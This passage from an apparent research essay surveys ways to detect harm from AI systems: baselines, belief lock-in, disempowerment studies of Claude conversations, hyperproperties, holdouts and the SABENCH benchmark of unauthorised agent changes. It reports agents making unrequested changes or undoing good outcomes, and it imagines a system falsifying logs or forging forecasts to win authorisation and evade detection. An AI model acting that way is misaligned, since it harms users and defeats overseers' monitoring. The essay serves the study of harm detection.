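where I is each person's power, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ sets how much the measure protects the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and two residents each have 1 bit, so that P is 0. If one loses her last choice while the other gains a million options, P falls slightly below 0, so the gain does not make up for the loss.

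With three residents, however, large enough gains for two can outweigh the third's loss. ξ would have to be about 10 to protect one resident's last choice against any gains to a thousand others who also start with 1 bit. No fact about the world determines the right value of ξ, so two designers with the same world model could disagree about whether a town had lost power overall.

### Beliefs that nobody can correct

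Qiu and colleagues describe how a population could become locked into a false belief even while everyone keeps receiving good evidence. In their model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity and tell an AI what they believe, and the AI reports their combined beliefs back to them. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

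Whether this leads to lock-in depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. With N agents, one of which is the AI, lock-in occurs if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors come to outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of converging on the truth is then zero. At or below the threshold it is one.

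The threshold seems low, but the model leaves out a lot, including conversations between people and any effect of group size on their trust. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to a poll of millions than to five friends. They add that fact-checking and AI capabilities that do not come from human opinion could counteract lock-in.

The model also raises a problem for reachability. Nothing prevents these people from noticing the feedback loop and trusting the AI less, so they are not locked in if reachability is judged by the best policy they could follow, but they are if it is judged by what they are predicted to do. A detector has to use one definition or the other. The best-policy definition could miss any lock-in that depends on habit or trust instead of physical obstacles, while the predictive definition could count a contented majority as locked in merely because none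 of them is likely to change their mind.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents talked with an "authority", another copy of the same model, about questions from an online debate forum. The authority seemed to be an expert but learned its views from the agents. In a run about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents started in two opposing camps and after 200 rounds held nearly the same view. The baseline here is the agents' opening beliefs, so this comparison alone cannot show how much they would have converged without the authority.

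Real conversations give weaker evidence of the same process. In WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new model versions and stayed lower. In some cases, variety increased over time, perhaps because people were finding new uses for the models. A fall in variety is consistent with lock-in, but it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became false or that people could no longer change them.

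### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and other important systems without a sudden takeover or any single transformative advance. AI would outcompete people for one role after another. As fewer people took part in these systems, people would have fewer ways of keeping them in line with human values. The paper argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe.

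By the end of this process, people could no longer steer the systems they depend on, and that harm is a loss of reachable futures. A detector could look for this inability without a baseline. But "gradual erosion" also describes a decline from an earlier level of influence, so detecting it before the end requires comparing people's influence over time. Deciding how much of the decline AI caused would require another comparison, for example with an economy in which people lost influence to large companies instead.

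Both depend on a forecast of how technology and institutions will develop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might regain roles that a detector had already counted as lost. A reachability-based definition avoids disputes about an alternative past but relies on predictions about the future, which are also hard to check.

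### Keeping every option but no longer choosing

A person can keep all her options and still lose autonomy. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a resident asks a chatbot to write her comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment supports the plan although she values the forest. She could have written her own comment, so no future was out of reach, but the chatbot has disempowered her.

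They call this situational disempowerment, and say that it concerns "outcomes, not capacities". People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their values, or their actions do not fit those values. An interaction with an AI assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves them in any of these directions. People can defer to someone else without being disempowered in this sense, as long as deferring does not distort their beliefs, values or actions.

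A person is defined as disempowered by comparison with her own values, not with another course of events. But to say that an interaction moved her away from those values, one needs to know how close she was to them before it or would have been without it. Chat transcripts rarely show either, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user asking it to make a personal decision for her.

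The study covered 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential for loss of autonomy in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort someone's view of reality, at 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

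These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that standard a "moderate" rating counts as agreement with "severe". The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or a risk factor such as emotional dependence.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270), and no distorted value judgements. They think these figures are probably too low, because many people never realise what happened or never return to mention it.

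User ratings did not reveal the problem either. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs. The share was below average for conversations with signs of distorted actions, which often included regret. Sharma and colleagues note that they had no data on how the same users would have rated less disempowering answers.

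In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The baseline is the earlier months. The rise might reflect changes in the models, but could also come from changes in who used Claude, who left ratings or how willing people were to discuss personal problems.

Developers can also test whether an assistant behaves in ways that seem likely to support autonomy. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated users. A language model judged whether each assistant showed a particular helpful behaviour or avoided a particular harmful one. These judgements compare the assistant with a written standard and use no baseline. The models did especially badly on several benchmarks related to autonomy:

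| Benchmark | Showed helpful behaviour | Avoided harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Giving information without deciding for the user | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Encouraging users to think for themselves | 51.9% | 22.9% |
| Leaving planning to the user | 34.4% | 0% |

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the 0% may come partly from problems with the test. Some failures are also debatable. In one conversation, a user weighing a job offer demanded a definite answer, and the model said to turn it down. The benchmark counts this as making the decision for the user, but someone who asks for a clear recommendation and can ignore it has not obviously lost autonomy.

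Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that passing a metric for supporting agency does not show that users become more autonomous or less dependent. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to follow real people who used different assistants or none. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials, which would provide the missing baseline.

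## What the baseline does to detection

A harm detector usually has no randomised trial to draw on, so its designer has to get a baseline from somewhere else, and any fault in the baseline becomes a fault in the detector's reports. The work on impact measures suggests which faults to expect. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, different baselines led agents to different kinds of bad behaviour. A detector earns no reward, but it makes the same comparison, so each kind of bad behaviour should correspond to an error in what it reports. These correspondences are an inference from experiments on agents, which did not test any detectors:

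| Baseline | What it can lead an agent to do | Error in a detector | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town when the system started | Prevent changes it did not cause | Attributes other people's changes to the system | The county closes its water scheme to new members, and the detector reports that the system cost the town an option |
| The town if the system had done nothing since the start | Undo its own good work | Reports a rescue as a deviation | The system gets the levee repaired, and the detector reports how much the dry town differs from a flooded one |
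| The town if the system had done nothing at the last step | Let a harm it started run its course | Treats harm already under way as normal | In March the system opens a valve that lets sewage into the reservoir. In June, doing nothing still means dirty water, so the detector reports no change |
| The town under a bad default action | Repeat the default's mistakes | Hides harm that the default would also have caused | The previous engineer would also have put off the levee repair, so the detector reports no harm from the flood |

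The starting-state baseline could cause many false reports. Suppose that 200 things change in the town over a year and the system caused two of them. A detector with this baseline attributes all 200 to the system, and 99% of those attributions are wrong. This matters less for an alarm, because the council may want to hear about the county's decision even though the system didn't cause it.

A designer can stop the detector from flagging rescues by counting only changes for the worse. But the vase experiment points to a more serious error. An agent saved a vase and then put it back on the belt to break, leaving the world exactly as it would have been without the agent. A detector with the same baseline would report no harm. It would also report no harm if the system's warning saved thirty people from a flood in March and its bad advice on water treatment killed ten of them in October, because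 without the system all thirty would have died in March.

Here the last-step baseline compares October's advice with silence in October, which gives the right answer. This baseline works only if the detector makes the comparison at the right time. In the sewage example, a comparison in March would have caught the harm if the detector's forecast had reached to June. A detector installed in April would miss it, because the open valve would already be part of the baseline.

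One partial remedy is to run several baselines and look at where they disagree. In the example of the town's five possible water suppliers, the county caused the difference between the loss since January and the loss compared with a year of inaction. The last-step comparison in December showed no loss, but the same comparison in summer, when the council took the system's advice to sell the pumping station, would have shown a loss of 0.4. Running several baselines doesn't reveal a harm that a bad default hides, unless one of the other baselines uses a better default.

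### One trajectory or two

Even with the right baseline, a comparison is harder to monitor than the state of the town, because it involves two courses of events and only one of them occurs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a course of events as a trace, which is a sequence of states, and studies what an observer needs in order to check trace properties and hyperproperties. The comparison is a hyperproperty, not a trace property, because it relates two traces.

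Some trace properties forbid a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can put right. "Fewer than thirty residents have ever drowned" is one such property. A monitor that watches only the actual year can report a violation as soon as rescuers find the thirtieth body, and no later event will make the report wrong.

An observer needs to compare two runs of a system to detect some violations. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a security rule under which any two runs that look the same to a member of the public at the start must continue to look the same. Neither run breaks the rule by itself, so their theory allows the observer to reset the system at any time and begin a new run. A researcher can do this with a gridworld, but nobody can return a town to an earlier state.

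A simulator largely removes the problem. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if every violation can be demonstrated with at most *k* traces, one can check for violations by running *k* copies of the system side by side and treating them as a single larger system. A researcher could simulate the town with and without the AI system in parallel and check the comparison as an ordinary property of the pair.

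A tester can also make part of the comparison outside a simulator, because the AI system is software and, unlike the town, can be restarted. The tester could ask it twice which pumps to buy, once with a note in its instructions that a pump manufacturer pays its developer and once without. If the advice changes and the tester has held any randomness fixed, the note about the payment caused the change. But this doesn't show which pumps the town would have bought after hearing the other advice.

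Checking a claim about an average takes more than two traces. Clarkson and Schneider consider a service agreement that requires the mean response time over all executions to stay below one second. No finite set of slow runs strictly refutes this, because enough quick runs could still bring the mean down. The same is true of a developer's claim that its system does no harm on average. Bad results can make the claim very unlikely, which is usually enough in practice, but a monitor can't identify a single moment when the system violated it.

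Lock-in also involves more than one trajectory, even though it needs no alternative past. Whether the town can still regain its water depends on its present state and all the futures that could follow from it, and Clarkson and Schneider show how to treat such facts as hyperproperties. A monitor can confirm that recovery was possible if it observes the town regaining its water, but ten years without recovery wouldn't prove that it was impossible, because the council may never have tried.

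### Constructing the missing year

A designer can supply the missing counterfactual run with a generator, the function that Chalupa and colleagues use to construct runs that a monitor cannot observe. If the designer fixes a function that takes the actual year and returns the year as it would have gone otherwise, harm becomes a property of the actual year alone. The monitor then only has to check whether the function's output is better than the actual year, but it cannot check whether the function is right.

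Chalupa and colleagues work out when such a replacement is safe. In their security example, the generator may produce extra runs, but it must include every run that began in a public state. If none of the generated runs looks the same to an outsider as the observed run, the monitor can safely report a violation.

The same idea works for harm. The generator could return every alternative year that the evidence leaves open, and the monitor would report harm only if the town does better in all of them. As long as the true alternative is in the set, every report of harm is correct. But such a monitor would rarely report anything. When the levee breaks, nobody without a gauge can rule out that the river rose too high even for a repaired levee, so the monitor does not report harm, although there is an 80% chance that the repair would have saved the town.

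Timing is a further difficulty. Chalupa and colleagues require that a generator only extend the runs it has already constructed as new observations arrive, and never withdraw one. But counterfactual years may have to be withdrawn, because a gauge reading found in December may rule out a year that was still possible in March. A generator could wait for complete evidence before producing anything, but that would suit an inquiry better than an alarm.

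### What the actual world has a record of

The evidence available to a detector also depends on how many traces a harm leaves. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical account of which hidden facts different observers can expect to agree on. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the bias of a die. They call a latent variable "natural" if it meets two conditions over the observable parts of a system:

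- Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to determine the variable. One can tell the colour of a bike from almost any small patch of a photograph of it.
- Mediation: once the variable is known, the parts give no further information about one another. If the bias of a die is known, earlier rolls do not help to predict later ones.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for chunks of gas that are far enough apart. Each chunk has the same temperature, and once you know it, learning the details of one chunk doesn't help you predict the details of another.

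Wentworth and Lorell prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for reliable translation between models. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts, and each has a latent variable that mediates between them. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions do. This would be useful for harm detection, because a detector would have to find harm in an advanced AI system's world model, which might use very different concepts from ours. But natural latents don't always exist. For two parts, an exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either part alone and the parts are independent given its value.

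Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss harm, so this example applies their conditions to a new case. The number of people who drowned in a flood nearly meets the redundancy condition, because the records of the death register, the cemetery and the pension office would each give roughly the same figure. It meets the mediation condition less well, because the register and the cemetery records also share names and dates. A list of who died would meet both conditions better.

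A counterfactual difference need not leave any such traces. In the example from Richens and colleagues, half of the patients who die after treatment 2 would have lived without it. The body, the death certificate and the autopsy are evidence of the death, but they don't show whether the patient would have lived without the treatment. Even with all three, the probability that a particular patient would have lived is still one half, which is 1 bit of uncertainty.

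Some counterfactual differences do leave many traces. Whether a repaired levee would have held depends on how high the river rose, and a river that reached 4.6 metres leaves gauge readings, photographs and mud on walls all along the valley. Anyone who knows that a repaired levee holds up to 5 metres can tell from any of these that it would have held. The difference is then about as redundant as the height of the river, provided that the observers share a correct model of the levee. How redundant a counterfactual difference is depends on whether the chance events that decide the alternative also left marks on the actual world.

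People and machines also record alternatives to what happened. Before she talks to an AI system, a resident may tell friends that she is going to vote yes. The council's minutes may include a rejected repair plan, and the system's log may list the options it considered and their predicted effects. A detector can read these records, but they show only what somebody intended or expected. The resident might have changed her mind without the system. If the system changed her vote gradually, it may also have changed how she remembers her earlier opinion. The log's predictions will be wrong wherever the model that produced them was wrong, and a system might falsify the log to hide its influence.

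Armstrong and Levinstein propose a measure of an AI's impact that depends on how widely its effects are recorded. They imagine an ideal reasoner who looks at a random sample of all the data in some part of the future, perhaps 50 years from now, and tries to tell whether the AI was ever turned on. The measure is the share of the data that the reasoner needs before the evidence favours one answer by a factor of ten. An AI that had reorganised the world would have left traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough. They argue that a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains, by contrast, very probably had a low impact.

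On this view, a large enough difference from the world without the AI should be easy to detect, as long as the reasoner knows what both worlds would look like. But as a definition of harm it has an obvious gap, because murdering that Londoner and destroying every trace of him would also count as low impact.

### Chaos and coarse variables

A detector that compared two worlds in full detail would find differences everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) illustrates this with a butterfly whose wings cause a tornado in Texas three weeks later, one that doesn't occur in an otherwise identical world without the butterfly. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence. If a tiny difference doubled every two days, it would grow about a millionfold in 40 days. Within a year, the detector would attribute almost every storm to the AI system.

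To avoid this, Armstrong and Levinstein group worlds by the values of chosen variables. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on every variable in the list, however differently their atoms are arranged. The penalty is then

R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|,

where V is one combination of values for all the variables, P(V | on) is its probability if the AI is turned on, and the maximum is over all combinations. Changing which storms occur therefore adds nothing to R if it leaves these probabilities the same.

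The formula works badly with many variables, although Armstrong and Levinstein want millions of them. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations. Suppose the town is equally likely to end up in any of one half of them with the AI, and in any of the other half without it. The two sets of futures don't overlap, but the largest gap in probability for a single combination is only about two in a million. Adding up the gaps instead of taking the largest would solve this. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula might work, and a designer who knows which harms matter could use a short list of variables instead.

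Which variables to keep depends on the questions the detector has to answer. For causal models, *What is Abstraction?* recommends including counterfactual questions. A model that records only whether the levee is intact and whether the town is dry can answer most questions about today. But it omits the height of the river, so it can't show what a repair would have achieved.

A coarse variable can also fail because it suits the actual world but not the unrealised one. In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, whether a variable is natural depends on the probabilities of the observations. If one half of a container of gas is hot and the other cold, no single temperature describes both. Similarly, "the council controls the water supply" is a useful summary in a town where the council holds the contract and the passwords and employs the staff. In the world where the AI system never arrived, a private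 company might hold the passwords while the council holds the contract. The variable would then have no clear value in that world, so the difference between the two worlds would have no clear value either.

Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar point about the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A programmer might define these as the signal on a particular wire, but in a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing. They argue that this doesn't matter for their purpose, which is to limit an AI by tracking so many variables that it can't change much without disturbing some of them. But it does matter for a harm detector, whose variables must mean the same thing in both worlds. If a detector measures deaths by counting entries in a register, a world where the registry office has collapsed will seem to have very few deaths.

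Grouping also works much better for populations than for individuals. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that no amount of intelligence can make some chaotic processes predictable, and that these seem to include some aspects of human brains. It may therefore be impossible to predict how one resident would have voted after a different conversation. The share of a thousand residents who would have voted yes could still be fairly predictable, just as the yearly risk of a flood is more predictable than any one storm.

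### Giving the system to only some people

The most direct way to get a baseline for a population is a randomised holdout, in which a developer withholds the system from a random group of people and compares them with those who have it. On average, the groups differ only in whether they have access. The comparison gives only average effects, so it can't show whether the system harmed a particular person, but it doesn't require a model of how people think.

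Comparing users with a holdout group is unreliable if the system also affects people who don't use it. Suppose a chatbot spreads a false belief that 10% of people would hold without it. After a year, 30% of users hold the belief, and so do 22% of the holdout group, some of whom heard it from friends. The chatbot has raised the share by 20 percentage points among users and 12 in the holdout group, an average of 16 if the groups are equally large. Comparing the two groups shows a rise of only 8 points.

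A holdout can also make a useless system look good. For example, a navigation app might save each of its users 5 minutes by sending them down side streets, where they delay an equal number of other drivers by 5 minutes each. Users would arrive 10 minutes sooner than non-users, although the app had saved no time overall. A holdout also can't reveal harm that falls on everyone at once. A vote to hand over the water supply, for instance, binds residents who never used the AI system as well as those who did.

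People may also adapt to a system over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles safely in tests. If human drivers become more aggressive around such cars after getting used to them, the safety record no longer predicts what will happen. A holdout that ended before people adapted would have the same weakness.

Developers can reduce spillovers by withholding the system from whole towns instead of individuals, but this requires many towns that don't influence one another much. If a system affects a national election or the world economy, developers have no comparable unaffected group to use as a control.

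Keeping a group unexposed is also hard. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world where a random event blocks the signal that would have turned the AI on. They point out that people would probably try again, so the baseline world might soon contain the same AI. Similarly, if people without access in a holdout borrow a neighbour's account or use a rival product, the holdout compares two groups that both use AI.

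### Asking a world model

Where a holdout is impossible, a world model can predict what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a guarantee from such a model holds only relative to the model, and the same is true of a judgement that harm occurred. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that a repaired levee gives way at 4.5 metres instead of 5, and the river passes 4.5 metres in 5% of years. The estimated chance that a repair would have saved the town then falls from 80% to 50%, and the expected harm falls from 24 deaths to 15.

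Errors about the alternative are harder to correct than errors about what happened. If the model predicts that the unrepaired levee will hold and the levee breaks, everyone can see the mistake. But the council never repaired the levee, so nothing in the town that year can show that the model was wrong about a repaired one. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as similar levees on other rivers.

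The same applies to a guardrail that compares releasing an answer with staying silent. It forecasts what would happen under each option, but its developer can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. The developer could check the forecasts for silence in cases where the guardrail withheld an answer, but those are the cases that looked dangerous, so they may reveal little about the rest. The developer could also withhold a small random share of the answers that the guardrail would have released, as a holdout for checking the model. This would work best for answers whose effects are frequent and local.

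Some errors cancel out in a comparison. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 4% if the system answers and 2% if it doesn't, and the model's estimates are 8% and 6%. Both estimates are too high, but the difference between them is correct at 2 percentage points. A guardrail that compares log-odds would still be wrong, because the true rise in log-odds is about 0.71 and the model's is about 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would release an answer it should withhold.

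Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification, and to err on the side of including too many possibilities. This is cautious for a state-based limit, because adding possible disasters makes the guardrail stricter. But when harm is measured by comparison with a world without the system, adding disasters to that world makes the system look less harmful. A cautious estimate would therefore have to be pessimistic about what the system does and optimistic about the alternative, which could make even useful systems look dangerous.

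### Checking what the user authorised

A detector can avoid these problems by comparing an agent's actions with a written standard instead of an alternative world. One such standard is authorisation. Clarkson and Schneider use access control as an example of a trace property, because each operation either is or isn't within the requester's rights. A monitor can check this from a log of the actual run.

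*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that do office work. It introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. After an agent finishes, a program collects every change it successfully made and subtracts the authorised ones:

collateral damage = changes made − (changes authorised explicitly or implicitly).

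The implicit category is very small. It covers marking a message as read after replying to it or handling it in a similar way. A separate check determines whether the agent completed the task. Neither check uses a language model as a judge.

In one SABENCH task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software fault that already has an open ticket. Four of the eleven models in the study also added a comment to the ticket, which nobody had requested. SABENCH records a reply with this extra change as a success with collateral damage, while a test that checked only whether the client got a reply would simply record a success.

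Across all 2,211 runs, the agents completed the task in 89.2% and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects that people outside the organisation could see, such as an email to a client.

Ambiguous requests caused much of the collateral damage. In 45 of the tasks, the user's request has more than one possible meaning, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The instructions tell the agent to ask in such cases, so the list of authorised changes is empty. The models made a change without asking in 38.8% of these runs, compared with a collateral damage rate of 8.4% in the other tasks.

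This affects how to read another of the study's main figures, that 12.8% of successful runs included collateral damage. Ambiguous tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them counts as successful. In the remaining tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. A test of task completion would still miss these failures, but they are much rarer.

The results also depend on where the benchmark's designers drew the boundary:

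| What counts as unauthorised | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Any change not on the list | 15.2% |
| Only changes to items the user had not authorised the agent to change at all | 13.3% |
| Only changes visible outside the organisation | 7.6% |

Three people who did not know the program's verdicts judged 106 possible changes from a sample of the tasks. A majority gave a definite answer for 78 of them and agreed with the program on 72. In all six disagreements, the program had flagged a change that the majority considered authorised. No majority gave a definite answer for the other 28 changes. So the program applies its boundary consistently, but people often don't know where the boundary should be, even in simple office tasks.

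Detecting unauthorised changes is easier than preventing them. In a follow-up, instructing three models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71%, but also reduced task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. The main experiment ran each model only once per task. The study's figures apply to office work and are not estimates of how often agents overstep in other settings.

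An authorisation standard avoids the errors in the table of baselines. It doesn't attribute the county's decision to the system, and it has no default action that could excuse a harm. But *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes collateral damage as a measure of noncompliance, not realised harm, and either can occur without the other. The unrequested comment on the ticket probably hurt nobody. An agent that sent an unrequested flood warning would also count as noncompliant, even if the warning saved lives.

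A harmful action can also be fully authorised. If a user tells an agent to cancel a patient's appointment, cancelling it complies with the standard, even though the patient never agreed. Failing to act also complies, so an agent that noticed the river rising and told nobody would pass. SABENCH checks only successful changes, so an agent could read private messages it had no need to see, or try and fail to delete a file, without affecting its score. The program also doesn't check what the agent tells the user, apart from messages the agent sends through its tools.

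That last omission is the most serious for manipulation and lock-in, because a system can obtain permission by persuading people to give it. Suppose the council decides to sell its pumping station after reading the AI system's forged forecasts, then authorises the system to carry out the sale. Every step of the sale is on the list, so a detector that checks only authorisation would report nothing.
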